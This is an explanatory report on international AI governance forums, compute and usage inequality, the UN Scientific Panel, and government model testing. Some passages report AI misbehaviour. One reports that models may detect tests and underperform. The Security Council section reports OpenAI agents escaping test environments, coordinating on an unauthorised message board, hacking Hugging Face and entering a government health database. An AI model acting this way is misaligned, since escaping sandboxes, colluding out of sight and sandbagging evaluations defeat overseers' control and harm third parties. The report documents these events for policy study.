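# International cooperation on AI safety and access to AI: the existing forums and whether they can deliver equal access

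## What countries share about AI and how unequal access is

Governments cooperate internationally on artificial intelligence (AI) to write rules for it, learn about its dangers and spread its use. They do this in standing or recurring forums, such as United Nations processes, summit series, clubs like the G7 and treaty organisations. However, companies control most of the technology. A few, nearly all of them American or Chinese, develop the frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, and a few own most of the chips that run them. Governments without such companies at home have to get what they want from AI by asking, buying or bargaining.

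In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told a conference in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Global Issues' *Guterres*. He also wanted developing countries to have the tools to build AI systems with their own data, languages and expertise. A General Assembly vote can give countries a seat, but having those tools requires electricity, chips and years of training, which a vote can't provide.

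### What one country can give another

A seat where rules are made is the easiest thing to give. It lets a government see drafts early, object to them and sometimes vote. But the seat is worth little if the companies that build the models don't have to follow the rules.

Safety knowledge consists of test results, methods, incident reports and research on what AI models can do wrong and how to prevent it. A government without its own testers has few other ways to judge a model that its hospitals or banks have begun to use. Sharing this knowledge does not use it up, so secrecy tends to be a bigger obstacle than cost.

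A closed model stays on its developer's machines. Users send it questions over the internet and receive answers, but they never get a copy of the model. The developer can end the service, and so can a government with power over the developer. In 2026, a suspension cut foreign users off from two models made by the US company Anthropic.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets and that determine the model's answers. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with the necessary hardware can run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. But these open-weight models don't improve on their own, so their users depend on developers to publish newer ones.

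Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run models. One country can sell chips to another, build a data centre there, or rent it time on machines at home. The provider can cut off access to rented machines, as it can with a closed model.

Skills take the longest to pass on. Capacity-building programmes train officials and engineers, and often provide equipment and money, so that a country can use, build or govern AI itself. Foreign governments and companies cannot withdraw skills that people have already learned, although trained engineers can emigrate.

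Recipients keep model weights, safety knowledge and skills permanently, so cautious givers hesitate to share them. Access to a closed model or rented compute is easier to offer because the provider can withdraw it, but for the same reason, relying on such access to run a tax office or a power grid is risky for the recipient.

Safety knowledge is also distinct in principle from capability sharing, which means giving another country the use of models, compute, data or skills, but the distinction blurs when the knowledge is detailed. Suppose that a testing institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, finds that a model can break into the controllers of a common type of water pump. If the institute told other governments only this finding, a water ministry would know to take precautions. If it added the success rate and the makes of controller at risk, the ministry would know which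 pumps to replace first. The institute could also share the whole test: the instructions that the testers gave the model, the software tools they connected to it, and the record of the attempts that worked. Another government would need all of this to check the finding for itself, but could also use it to attack water pumps. Careful editing can reduce the risk slightly, but checking this kind of result requires reproducing it. A country that others do not trust with a dangerous ability will therefore tend to receive less detailed safety knowledge too, even if equal treatment is part of a forum's rules.

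### Three meanings of equal access

"Equal access" can mean the same rules for all, the same resources for all, or the same ability to benefit. A hypothetical example shows how much these meanings can differ. A developer sells the use of its model to anyone in the world for 20 dollars a month, under the same contract. Two countries have ten million people each, but the average income is 60,000 dollars a year in one and 1,000 dollars in the other.

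The offer meets the standard of the same rules, since nobody faces a special price or a ban, but it falls far short of the standard of the same resources. A year's subscription costs 240 dollars, which is 0.4% of average income in the rich country and 24% in the poor one, so nearly all the use will be in the rich country.

If the developer now drops the price to zero and gives every person the same monthly allowance, resources are equal as far as the model goes, but the ability to benefit is still far from equal. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries (ITU, 2026, published in November). If the two imaginary countries are typical of their groups, 9.3 million people in the rich country and 3.2 million in the poor one can log in, and some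 of those users will find that the model handles their language badly.

For a poor country to benefit as much as a rich one, it would have to be given more connections, training and work on local languages. Resources would then be unequal, and the rules probably would be too, since some countries would need special terms. As long as countries start from different places, no arrangement can meet all three standards of equality at once, so one government can call an arrangement equal and another can call it unfair without either being wrong about the facts.

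Some argue that frontier models are the wrong thing to equalise. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* traces the differences between countries to electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions, and argues that developing economies can gain most from "small AI", meaning affordable systems for one task, adapted to local needs. This is persuasive for a crop-advice service, but less so where a country needs to match what others have. For instance, a country that defends its networks with a cheaper tool may lose to attackers who use the strongest models.

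### Five tests of access

Because the word "access" stretches so far, any arrangement that promises it needs breaking down. Five questions do most of the work.

1. Who may join? An offer may be open to every state, to allies only, or to whoever the members invite.
2. Who decides? The recipients may share in decisions about terms and priorities, or the giver may settle them alone.
3. What is delivered? A declaration, a test report, an account on a closed model, a file of weights and a shipment of chips are all "cooperation", and they are worth very different amounts.
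4. Can the giver withdraw it? This covers both the legal right to stop and the practical power to do so.
5. Can the recipient put it to use? Chips need electricity, weights need chips, and all of it needs people who know what to do.

Anyone may buy the 20-dollar subscription, but it falls short on nearly every other criterion. The developer alone sets the terms, provides the model's answers but not its weights, and can end the service at any time. In the poorer country, two people in three could not log in even if the service were free. No one can take back an open-weight model, but people may still be unable to use it because they lack the hardware.

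### Who owns the compute and who builds the models

Compute is the most unequally distributed of the resources for which there are decent figures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware, counts the chips that major buyers acquire in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. By that measure, five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The estimate covers chips from five makers and misses some owners. It also measures who owns the chips, not where they are or who uses them. For example, a chip that Google runs in Finland counts towards Google's total even if a bank in Brazil rents it.

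The evidence on location is weaker. *Compute Power by Geography*, a Visuals for Humans chart built on another Epoch dataset, adds up the peak speed of 482 AI chip clusters with recorded locations and performance. The United States has 77.6% of the total, China has 10.8%, and all other countries together have 11.6%. The chart leaves out clusters without coordinates or performance data, and clusters at undisclosed sites, including military ones, seem the most likely to be missing. The two measures point the same way, but they don't independently confirm each other because both use Epoch's data.

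Owning AI chips doesn't give a country control over their supply. Almost all the computing power behind notable AI models comes from chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field. China is trying to make its own chips, but its output is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. So even the two leading countries depend on others for part of the supply chain, and every other country depends on those two.

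The development of large models is about as concentrated. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, charts 104 new large language models for the United States in 2024–25 and 62, 9, 6 and 2 for the next four countries, which puts the American share at 57% among the five. For the most compute-intensive language models of recent years, MUFG gives about 70%. Fewer countries qualify as the compute threshold rises. When the writer Dror Poleg added up estimated training compute instead of counting models, using data to August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

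Such counts depend on how large a system must be to qualify and which country it is assigned to. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* includes systems whose training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. This threshold is far below the computation used to train the best models, so a country can appear in the chart without having a system that rivals them. The chart assigns each system to the country where its main organisation is based, even if the system was trained on machines abroad or its staff came from other countries.

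Counts of models also don't measure a country's AI expertise. Stanford's index ranks China first in AI publications, citations and patents, and smaller countries such as Switzerland and Singapore highest in AI researchers per head. A country may have the skills to build a strong model but lack the chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that most AI compute probably does not go to the top frontier developers, though it thought their share could become much larger within a few years. A government that wants some of the remaining compute must outbid commercial customers.

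### Who uses AI

Use per person is distributed differently across countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) provides the broadest estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. The company bases this estimate on anonymised data from its own software and corrects for devices, operating systems, internet penetration and population. The underlying method covers 147 economies. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between use and gross domestic product (GDP).

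The latest figures, for the second quarter of 2026, show that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI, according to Microsoft data that the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported in September. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate at 73.3%, followed by Singapore at 64.3%, though neither is a frontier power on the measures above. The United States, whose companies own most of the compute, ranked 21st in the first quarter at 31.3%. A country can therefore use AI heavily without having a frontier developer at home, though wealth seems to help a great deal.

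In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of people in the Global North (the wealthy industrial countries) used AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South (the developing countries). Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and in percentage points it is, from 9.8 in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 in the first quarter of 2026 and 12.6 in the second. The ratio between the two rates has changed little. People in the North were about 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI in early 2025 and 1.78 times as likely in the second quarter of 2026. Use is growing at a similar proportional rate in both groups, but the South started from a much lower level and is not catching up.

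Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) reports greater uncertainty for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where coverage is thin. A more basic limit is that the estimates count everyone who used a product in the period once, whether they tried a free chatbot one evening or ran the strongest model all day. The figures therefore cannot show whether poorer countries get the same quality of AI as richer ones.

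A second measure, based on quite different data, gives similar results for the countries with the highest use. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, divides the number of separate visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites by total population. Average use across the countries in GPAI, the OECD's partnership on AI, rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later, while use in Singapore rose from 36% to 63%. These web-traffic estimates miss AI inside other software and are less reliable for small jurisdictions. Counting only three American sites is reasonable for GPAI countries, where nearly everyone who visits another chatbot also visits one of these, but it would not work for China, where none of the three is available.

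Anthropic's figures cover only its own chatbot, Claude, but they include poorer countries. Its index compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of working-age people, so a score of 1 means use in line with population. In September 2025 Singapore scored 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Income explains much of the difference. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per head had, on average, a 0.7% higher index. If that relation holds across large income gaps, a country with a tenth of another's income would have about a fifth of its use per person. In January 2026 Anthropic still found income to be a good predictor of the differences between countries. Because the index covers only one product, it understates AI use wherever people prefer a rival, perhaps a cheaper one, and that may well be the case in the countries with the lowest scores.

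### Connection and language

In November 2026 the ITU estimated that 76% of the world's population, or 6.3 billion people, used the internet and 2 billion were offline. That is a somewhat smaller share offline than the "one-third of humanity" Guterres gave in July. In low-income countries, the ITU put internet use at 32%. A year earlier, Giga, a UN programme to connect schools, reported the ITU's estimate for the same group as 23%. The ITU revises its past estimates when new data arrive, so part of that increase may be correction rather than growth.

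Even someone who is online may be able to open a text message service but not upload a document or talk to a model by voice. ITU also estimates that 5G networks reach 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones, and that the average mobile broadband subscription carries 20 gigabytes a month in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income ones. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs a median 6.1% of income per head, three times the usual target for affordability.

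Raising internet access in the South to the North's level would close a little under half of the gap in AI use, according to a rough calculation from Microsoft's figures. Microsoft puts internet access at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. Combined with its usage estimates for the first quarter of 2026, that gives about 31 AI users for every hundred people online in the North and 23 in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and its own present rate of use among those online, about 21% of its people would use AI instead of 15.4%. The calculation is crude because the internet access data are older and cover all ages, and because Microsoft already uses internet penetration to adjust its usage estimates, which builds in some of the link. Still, it suggests that better internet access alone would leave a large gap. Differences in digital skills (70.1% in the North and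 48.2% in the South, by Microsoft's figures), prices and language may explain the rest.

Language is the hardest of these to measure by country. The usual benchmark, MMMLU, contains the same knowledge questions in 14 languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. Models have improved quickly on such tests. On a Japanese translation of an earlier English benchmark, accuracy rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 to 80% with GPT-4o in 2024, and the gap with English shrank from 20 points to 9. On a harder version, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Microsoft thinks such gains help explain the recent surge in AI use in Asia.

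They may, but the benchmark supports only part of that argument. Its 14 languages don't include Thai or Turkish, though Thailand and Turkey are among the fast growers that Microsoft lists. It also leaves out Urdu, Amharic, Hausa and Vietnamese, each with tens of millions of speakers. The average across the 14 can rise while the weakest language lags, and an exam question in standard written Swahili is quite different from a farmer's voice message in a local dialect. For most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, nobody has published a comparable score.

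### Kinds of forum

The forums where governments discuss these inequalities differ in who can join and in what their decisions can do. Universal forums, such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, are open to every state. In limited-membership forums, such as the G7, the members choose who joins. Small groups of similar states can agree faster and trust each other with more, but the states outside have no say in the result, even when it shapes the products they will later buy.

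A binding agreement is a treaty. Governments negotiate and sign the text, then each state ratifies it under its own law, and it creates legal duties only for the states that ratify it. A declaration or voluntary code creates no legal duties, so a government that ignores one damages at most its reputation. Whether a forum is universal does not determine whether it can produce binding agreements. The Global Dialogue is universal but cannot bind anyone, while the Council of Europe, a limited body that lets some non-member states join its treaties, has opened a binding convention on AI for signature. Treaties bind states, and a treaty duty applies to a company only when a state writes it into national law.

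| Forum | Founded | Members | Can it bind states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2025 | 193 (all UN members) | No |
| ITU | 1865 | 194 | Yes on radio spectrum; its technical standards are voluntary |
| OECD | 1961 | 38 (end of 2025) | Not through its AI Principles |
| G7 | 1975 | 7, plus the EU | No |
| G20 | 1999 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | No |
| Council of Europe | 1949 | 46 | Yes, states that ratify its AI convention |
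| AI summit series | 2023 | None fixed; the host invites | No |
| International network of testing institutes | 2024 | 10 at its launch | No |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 2026 | Still admitting states | Its founding treaty binds members |

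## The UN Global Dialogue and its Scientific Panel

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is paired with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives all member states a common account of what the technology can do and its risks. Both are based on resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025 after months of negotiation between governments. The resolution carried out a promise in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology from September 2024. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, welcomed it as a substantive step at a time when consensus was hard to find, but the consensus lasted less than six months.

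### What resolution 79/325 allows

The Dialogue may take up seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to AI applications and their skills in high-performance computing
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI
- the compatibility of different countries' approaches to governing it
- human rights
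- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The second and the last of these mention access, in mild terms. The resolution refers to access to "applications", which could mean either a crop-advice app or a frontier model, and it doesn't mention export controls on chips. It limits both bodies to non-military AI.

The Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside a larger UN conference. Ministers, companies, academics and campaigners share the programme, and the Panel presents its annual report. Two days is short for so many governments, since five-minute speeches from 170 of them would alone take more than 14 hours.

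For each session, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary. The summary is not binding, because the resolution does not provide for governments to sign it or vote on it. Even a vote would have changed little, since the Assembly can decide the UN's own budget and appointments but can only make recommendations on most other matters.

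The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must give the General Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and they may add shorter briefs on single themes. They synthesise existing research and don't test models themselves. Up to twice a year, the Panel's co-chairs also update the Assembly and hear governments' views.

Governments may nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General publishes the criteria, runs an open call and recommends a list of 40, which the Assembly appoints as a group. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, UN employees are ineligible, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The first call drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technologies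 office reviewed the candidates.

The United States, China and Germany each have two members on the Panel, and 34 other countries have one each. American and Chinese members together hold four of the 40 seats, a far smaller share than their countries have of the leading models. Eight members come from Africa. The co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

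The resolution created no new budget for the Dialogue or the Panel. The Secretary-General has to provide staff "within existing resources", and states, companies and foundations may contribute if their contributions are public. The Panel lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund, as its donors and acknowledges that it could not have done its work without them. Travel money for delegates from developing countries also depends on voluntary contributions, so a poor country's attendance in Geneva may depend on a richer country paying for the travel.

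### The vote on the Panel's members

Guterres's list of 40 nominees reached the Assembly in February 2026. Members filled two seats on a UN inspection body without a vote at the same meeting, but the United States requested a recorded vote on the Panel. The Assembly approved the Panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. European allies of the United States voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to a report carried by Newsday.

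The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, whom its delegate linked to a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the whole list of experts, so a government could not reject just one. The UN's meeting summary includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

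### The Panel's preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. The members first met in March and had about three months to prepare it, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Staff of the UN University helped with the drafting, and several UN agencies supplied rapporteurs. Wider consultation with outside experts was to come later. In the February debate, Britain had urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The report's short account of its method covers the meetings and the members' independence, but not how they settled disagreements. The members affirm that they broadly agree with the findings, though each does not necessarily endorse every point.

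Its main finding is that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level scientific reasoning, the best models answered 36% of questions correctly in 2023 and about 95% by spring 2026. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

The Panel gives several reasons why such tests are a poor guide to safety. Developers design most safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. A model's training data may have included the answers. The model may also detect that it is being tested and perform worse than it could, which would lead testers to underestimate a dangerous ability. Policymakers therefore face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma, in which they can either act now on weak evidence or wait for good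 evidence and perhaps act too late.

Like other counts, the report finds that the United States and China lead in building AI, and it adds that private companies made 91% of the notable models of 2025. The Panel also says that single firms hold 80% or more of the world market at several steps of the supply chain. One is the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. As a result, private companies make many of the decisions about safeguards, release and access.

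The Panel's account of divides between countries is the part most useful for assessing equal access. It distinguishes having AI from being able to influence how others develop it, which it says requires computing infrastructure, trained people, and officials who understand the technology well enough to regulate it. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff. The Panel warns that countries that depend on foreign models and cloud services may gain access while losing practical control over standards and safeguards.

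Access also doesn't guarantee benefit. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease, and it prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat the patients it found. In Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so two countries with the same subscription may not get equally safe products.

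The Panel mentions only in passing that national security considerations "will likely restrict access to the most powerful models", but the point deserves more attention. It means the Panel considers it likely that some countries will not get the strongest models. To reduce dependence and make this lack of access matter less, the Panel recommends wider access to compute, support for regional development and investment in more languages.

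The Panel's report is a competent survey by a diverse group, but it adds little new evidence. For its points about developers' control of test data and about the evidence dilemma, it cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose first author is Bengio, so the two reports do not independently confirm these points. The Panel is open about what it does not know, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and whether existing governance measures work. It found more than 40 types of such measures but little evidence of their effects. It is less detached about the UN, its host. It starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale, and calls a UN platform a "promising option" for continuous talks with developers. The Panel may well be right, but this is close to a policy recommendation, and the Panel isn't supposed to prescribe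 policy.

The web page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French.

### The first session in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026 with Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia as co-chairs. More than 4,200 participants came from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*.

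The attendance was a change from earlier discussions of AI governance. According to a 2025 UN count cited in the Panel's report, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had no part in the major ones. If both counts refer to UN members, and if the nearly 170 states all sent officials, more than 90 of those 118 countries must have attended. The Dialogue's website makes a larger claim, that "for the first time, every country has a seat at the table of AI", though by the same count more than 20 member states were absent.

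Delegations wanted both access to AI and enough governing skill to set the conditions under which it enters their countries. EJIL: Talk! identifies universal access as the one recurring theme that suits the UN's development work and could lead to actual commitments. Delegations had less in common on other topics and were split over whether to mention human rights at all. Many asked for some coordination of rules but said little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security.

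Governments can agree on "universal access" more easily while nobody has to define it, because a government can support the phrase and still refuse to share anything but training courses. The programme grouped capacity-building, access, "digital foundations" and open-source models in a single cluster, so a country that wants chips and a country that offers courses can speak on the same agenda item without negotiating with each other.

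The resolution left the harder work for the second session, in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of that session are to consult governments and "agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, drawing in part on the Geneva summary. These understandings then go to a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The resolution sets no voting rule for the consultations. If the co-chairs seek consensus, as they probably will, a government that wants a weak text can get one by refusing to agree to anything stronger. The Assembly may also decide at the review whether to continue the Dialogue and the Panel.

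### The debates of September 2026

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in New York raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. More delegations discussed AI than climate change or human rights. These figures come from the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, as reported in Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). They measure attention to AI, and they count a speech that mentions it in one sentence the same as a speech entirely about it.

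The Security Council also took up the subject on 23 September. Under the UN Charter, the Council can take decisions that all member states must carry out, which the Assembly cannot do on AI policy, but any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them. The Council had held a general debate on AI a year earlier, under South Korea's presidency. The United Nations reported that Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told that debate that "super-powerful AI" was about to flood people's lives and politics, and that the way forward was resilience.

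*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the 2026 meeting as the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency that month, argued that AI is a matter of international security because it gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. New evidence for this argument came from a brief that the Scientific Panel published just as the Assembly opened. It described an incident in July in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI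 agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

Speakers from outside government made fairly specific proposals. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other of weaknesses. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models. All of these proposals concern safety knowledge or restraint. They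 would help a country without AI companies learn sooner that a model was dangerous, but would not help it gain access to frontier models.

Governments disagreed more. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules within the UN and build a global system of governance (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua's Chinese service). Britain stressed safety and openness by companies. China asked for cooperation that gives development and security equal weight. Russia's delegate wanted humans to keep control of AI, but with each state setting its own controls and only governments taking part in international talks. The meeting was a briefing, which lets members state their views, and it created no new obligation for any state or company.

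### The US case and the replies to it

The United States set out its position in several statements in 2026. At the February vote, the US delegate told the UN to keep to its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also argued that AI will decide economic and strategic competition in this century, and that the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" it.

The third strand is an alternative, which Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg set out in a speech in June. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he urged governments to see AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. He proposed "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs through partnerships among free-market economies, and rejected the idea that each country should build its whole technology supply chain at home. Such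 partnerships could give some countries access to AI, though the United States would have a large say in who counts as a partner.

In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump rejected outright what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause.

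The complaint about regulation is wrong if taken literally, because neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can regulate anything. The Assembly also created both without a vote. The argument about core missions is weak too, because the American list of those missions includes peace and security, the ground on which France brought AI to the Council. Kratsios's word "drift" suggests a better argument. Forums that begin with talk can produce common understandings, then expectations, and eventually rules that other countries write into law and apply to American companies. The resolution's 2027 timetable is designed for the first of these steps. Sympathetic observers also expected something like this. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) described the UN's effort as partly one "to consider possible curbs" on the technology's future use.

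Guterres's reply, at the launch of the Panel's report, was that the further AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have, and he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He had earlier defended the Panel as a way for states to engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity. In September he went further and called for work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

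Developing countries responded mainly by calling for inclusion. Uruguay, speaking in February for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked for international frameworks that guarantee them a fair part in shaping AI governance, and regretted that anyone had called a vote. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran's delegate insisted that developing countries' voices "must be heard". These replies reflect the position of countries that are not in the AI race but will have to live with its results, and they don't directly address the American argument about competition.

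Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's stance even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) similarly describes China as open to international oversight within the UN. The United States is clearly isolated in votes and speeches, but less so in substance, because Russia also wants each state to decide its own controls. China has so far given up little by being open to oversight, since no UN proposal yet requires a Chinese company to submit a model for testing or to share one.

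### What the Dialogue can change

The appointment of the Panel is the clearest decision to follow from resolution 79/325, and its effects are visible but modest. Forty researchers now produce findings that any ministry can read without paying a company or belonging to an alliance. About two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Panel gave governments a written account of the incident, and its co-chair then spoke to the Security Council. The Panel therefore has some influence on what governments discuss, although France chose the topic for its own reasons. It is hard to find a law, a chip shipment or a release of model access that any government attributes to the Panel or the Dialogue.

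Of the five tests of access, the two bodies do best on membership. Every state may attend, and nobody can take back a published report. They give countries information and a chance to be heard, but a country can use these only if its officials have the time and training. The resolution also gives the Panel no right to demand test results from developers, so its members work largely from what companies, testing institutes and academics have already published. If a company keeps a dangerous finding to itself, a country that relies on the Panel will not learn of it.

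More money would help the Dialogue with travel, translation and staff, but would not let it enforce commitments. Enforcement would require a treaty, which the United States can refuse to join, or a Security Council decision, which it can veto. Without either, the Dialogue can still make promises specific enough for others to check, rather than general pledges to bridge divides. For example, the common understandings of 2027 could state how many computing hours universities in the poorest countries will receive, from which provider and by what date. Delegates at the next session could then ask whether the universities received them.

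## How governments share knowledge about AI risks

Most knowledge about the dangers of a new closed model starts inside the company that built it. Before a health ministry abroad can use that knowledge, the company has to let outsiders test the model or read the company's own test results. Those outsiders then have to be free to share what they learn, and they have to share it with the ministry. Since 2023, governments have tried to support this exchange through summits, a network of testing institutes and an international scientific report. In September 2026, the United States and China also agreed on a channel for AI incidents that only they will use.

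### From the laboratory to a foreign ministry

A developer's staff test a model first, and the company then decides which outsiders may test it and how much of it they may see. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. With black-box access, testers send the model questions and read its answers, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the scores it gives each possible next word. White-box access gives testers full access to the weights, the design, the training data and the developer's documents.

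The depth of a tester's access to a model affects what a test can prove. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. With black-box access, the tester can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. The tester can try to trick the model into answering, but failed attempts don't prove that no trick will ever work. If the developer supplies a version without safeguards, the tester can measure the model's ability directly. A government would want that measurement because criminals may get round the safeguards or steal the weights.

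Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of giving testers access to a model, including theft of the model, tampering, stolen login details and access that continues after the test ends. They argue that nobody has mapped these risks well, so developers restrict access and testers go without information they need. Google supported the project and staff of frontier developers joined its workshops, so the paper may reflect companies' worries more than testers' complaints. The paper covers only private testers and independent researchers. Developers would probably worry more about giving access to a foreign government's institute, since exploitation by states is one of the dangers the paper describes.

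Most government testing depends on the developer's consent. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Under such agreements, the developer can decide how much access to give and for how long, and can decline to renew. The main exception is the European Union, whose AI Act gives the European Commission legal power to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models.

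In November 2024, the British and American institutes published results from joint tests, under their agreement, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model solved 90% of the British institute's easiest hacking tasks and 36% of those at the next difficulty level. The institutes cautioned that their time and resources were limited, and they did not publish the questions behind their most sensitive tests. Other governments could therefore learn roughly how capable the model was, but could not check the results or repeat the tests on the next model.

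The details of such tests could also help attackers, so bodies tend to share them only with others they already trust. An institute that has promised a developer confidentiality can't give the findings to a third government without permission. Hurel and colleagues also describe national and private testing methods as "socialised but not always shared". A bank regulator in a country with no institute therefore relies mainly on the developer's own safety report, even though the developer has a commercial interest in the product.

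### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, partly so that governments would no longer have to rely on companies' word. The summit's declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and both the United States and China signed it. Three more summits have followed, each with a different host and emphasis.

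| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Who refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None of the governments invited |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China attended the ministers' session but did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, with the EU and the African Union | The United States and the United Kingdom |
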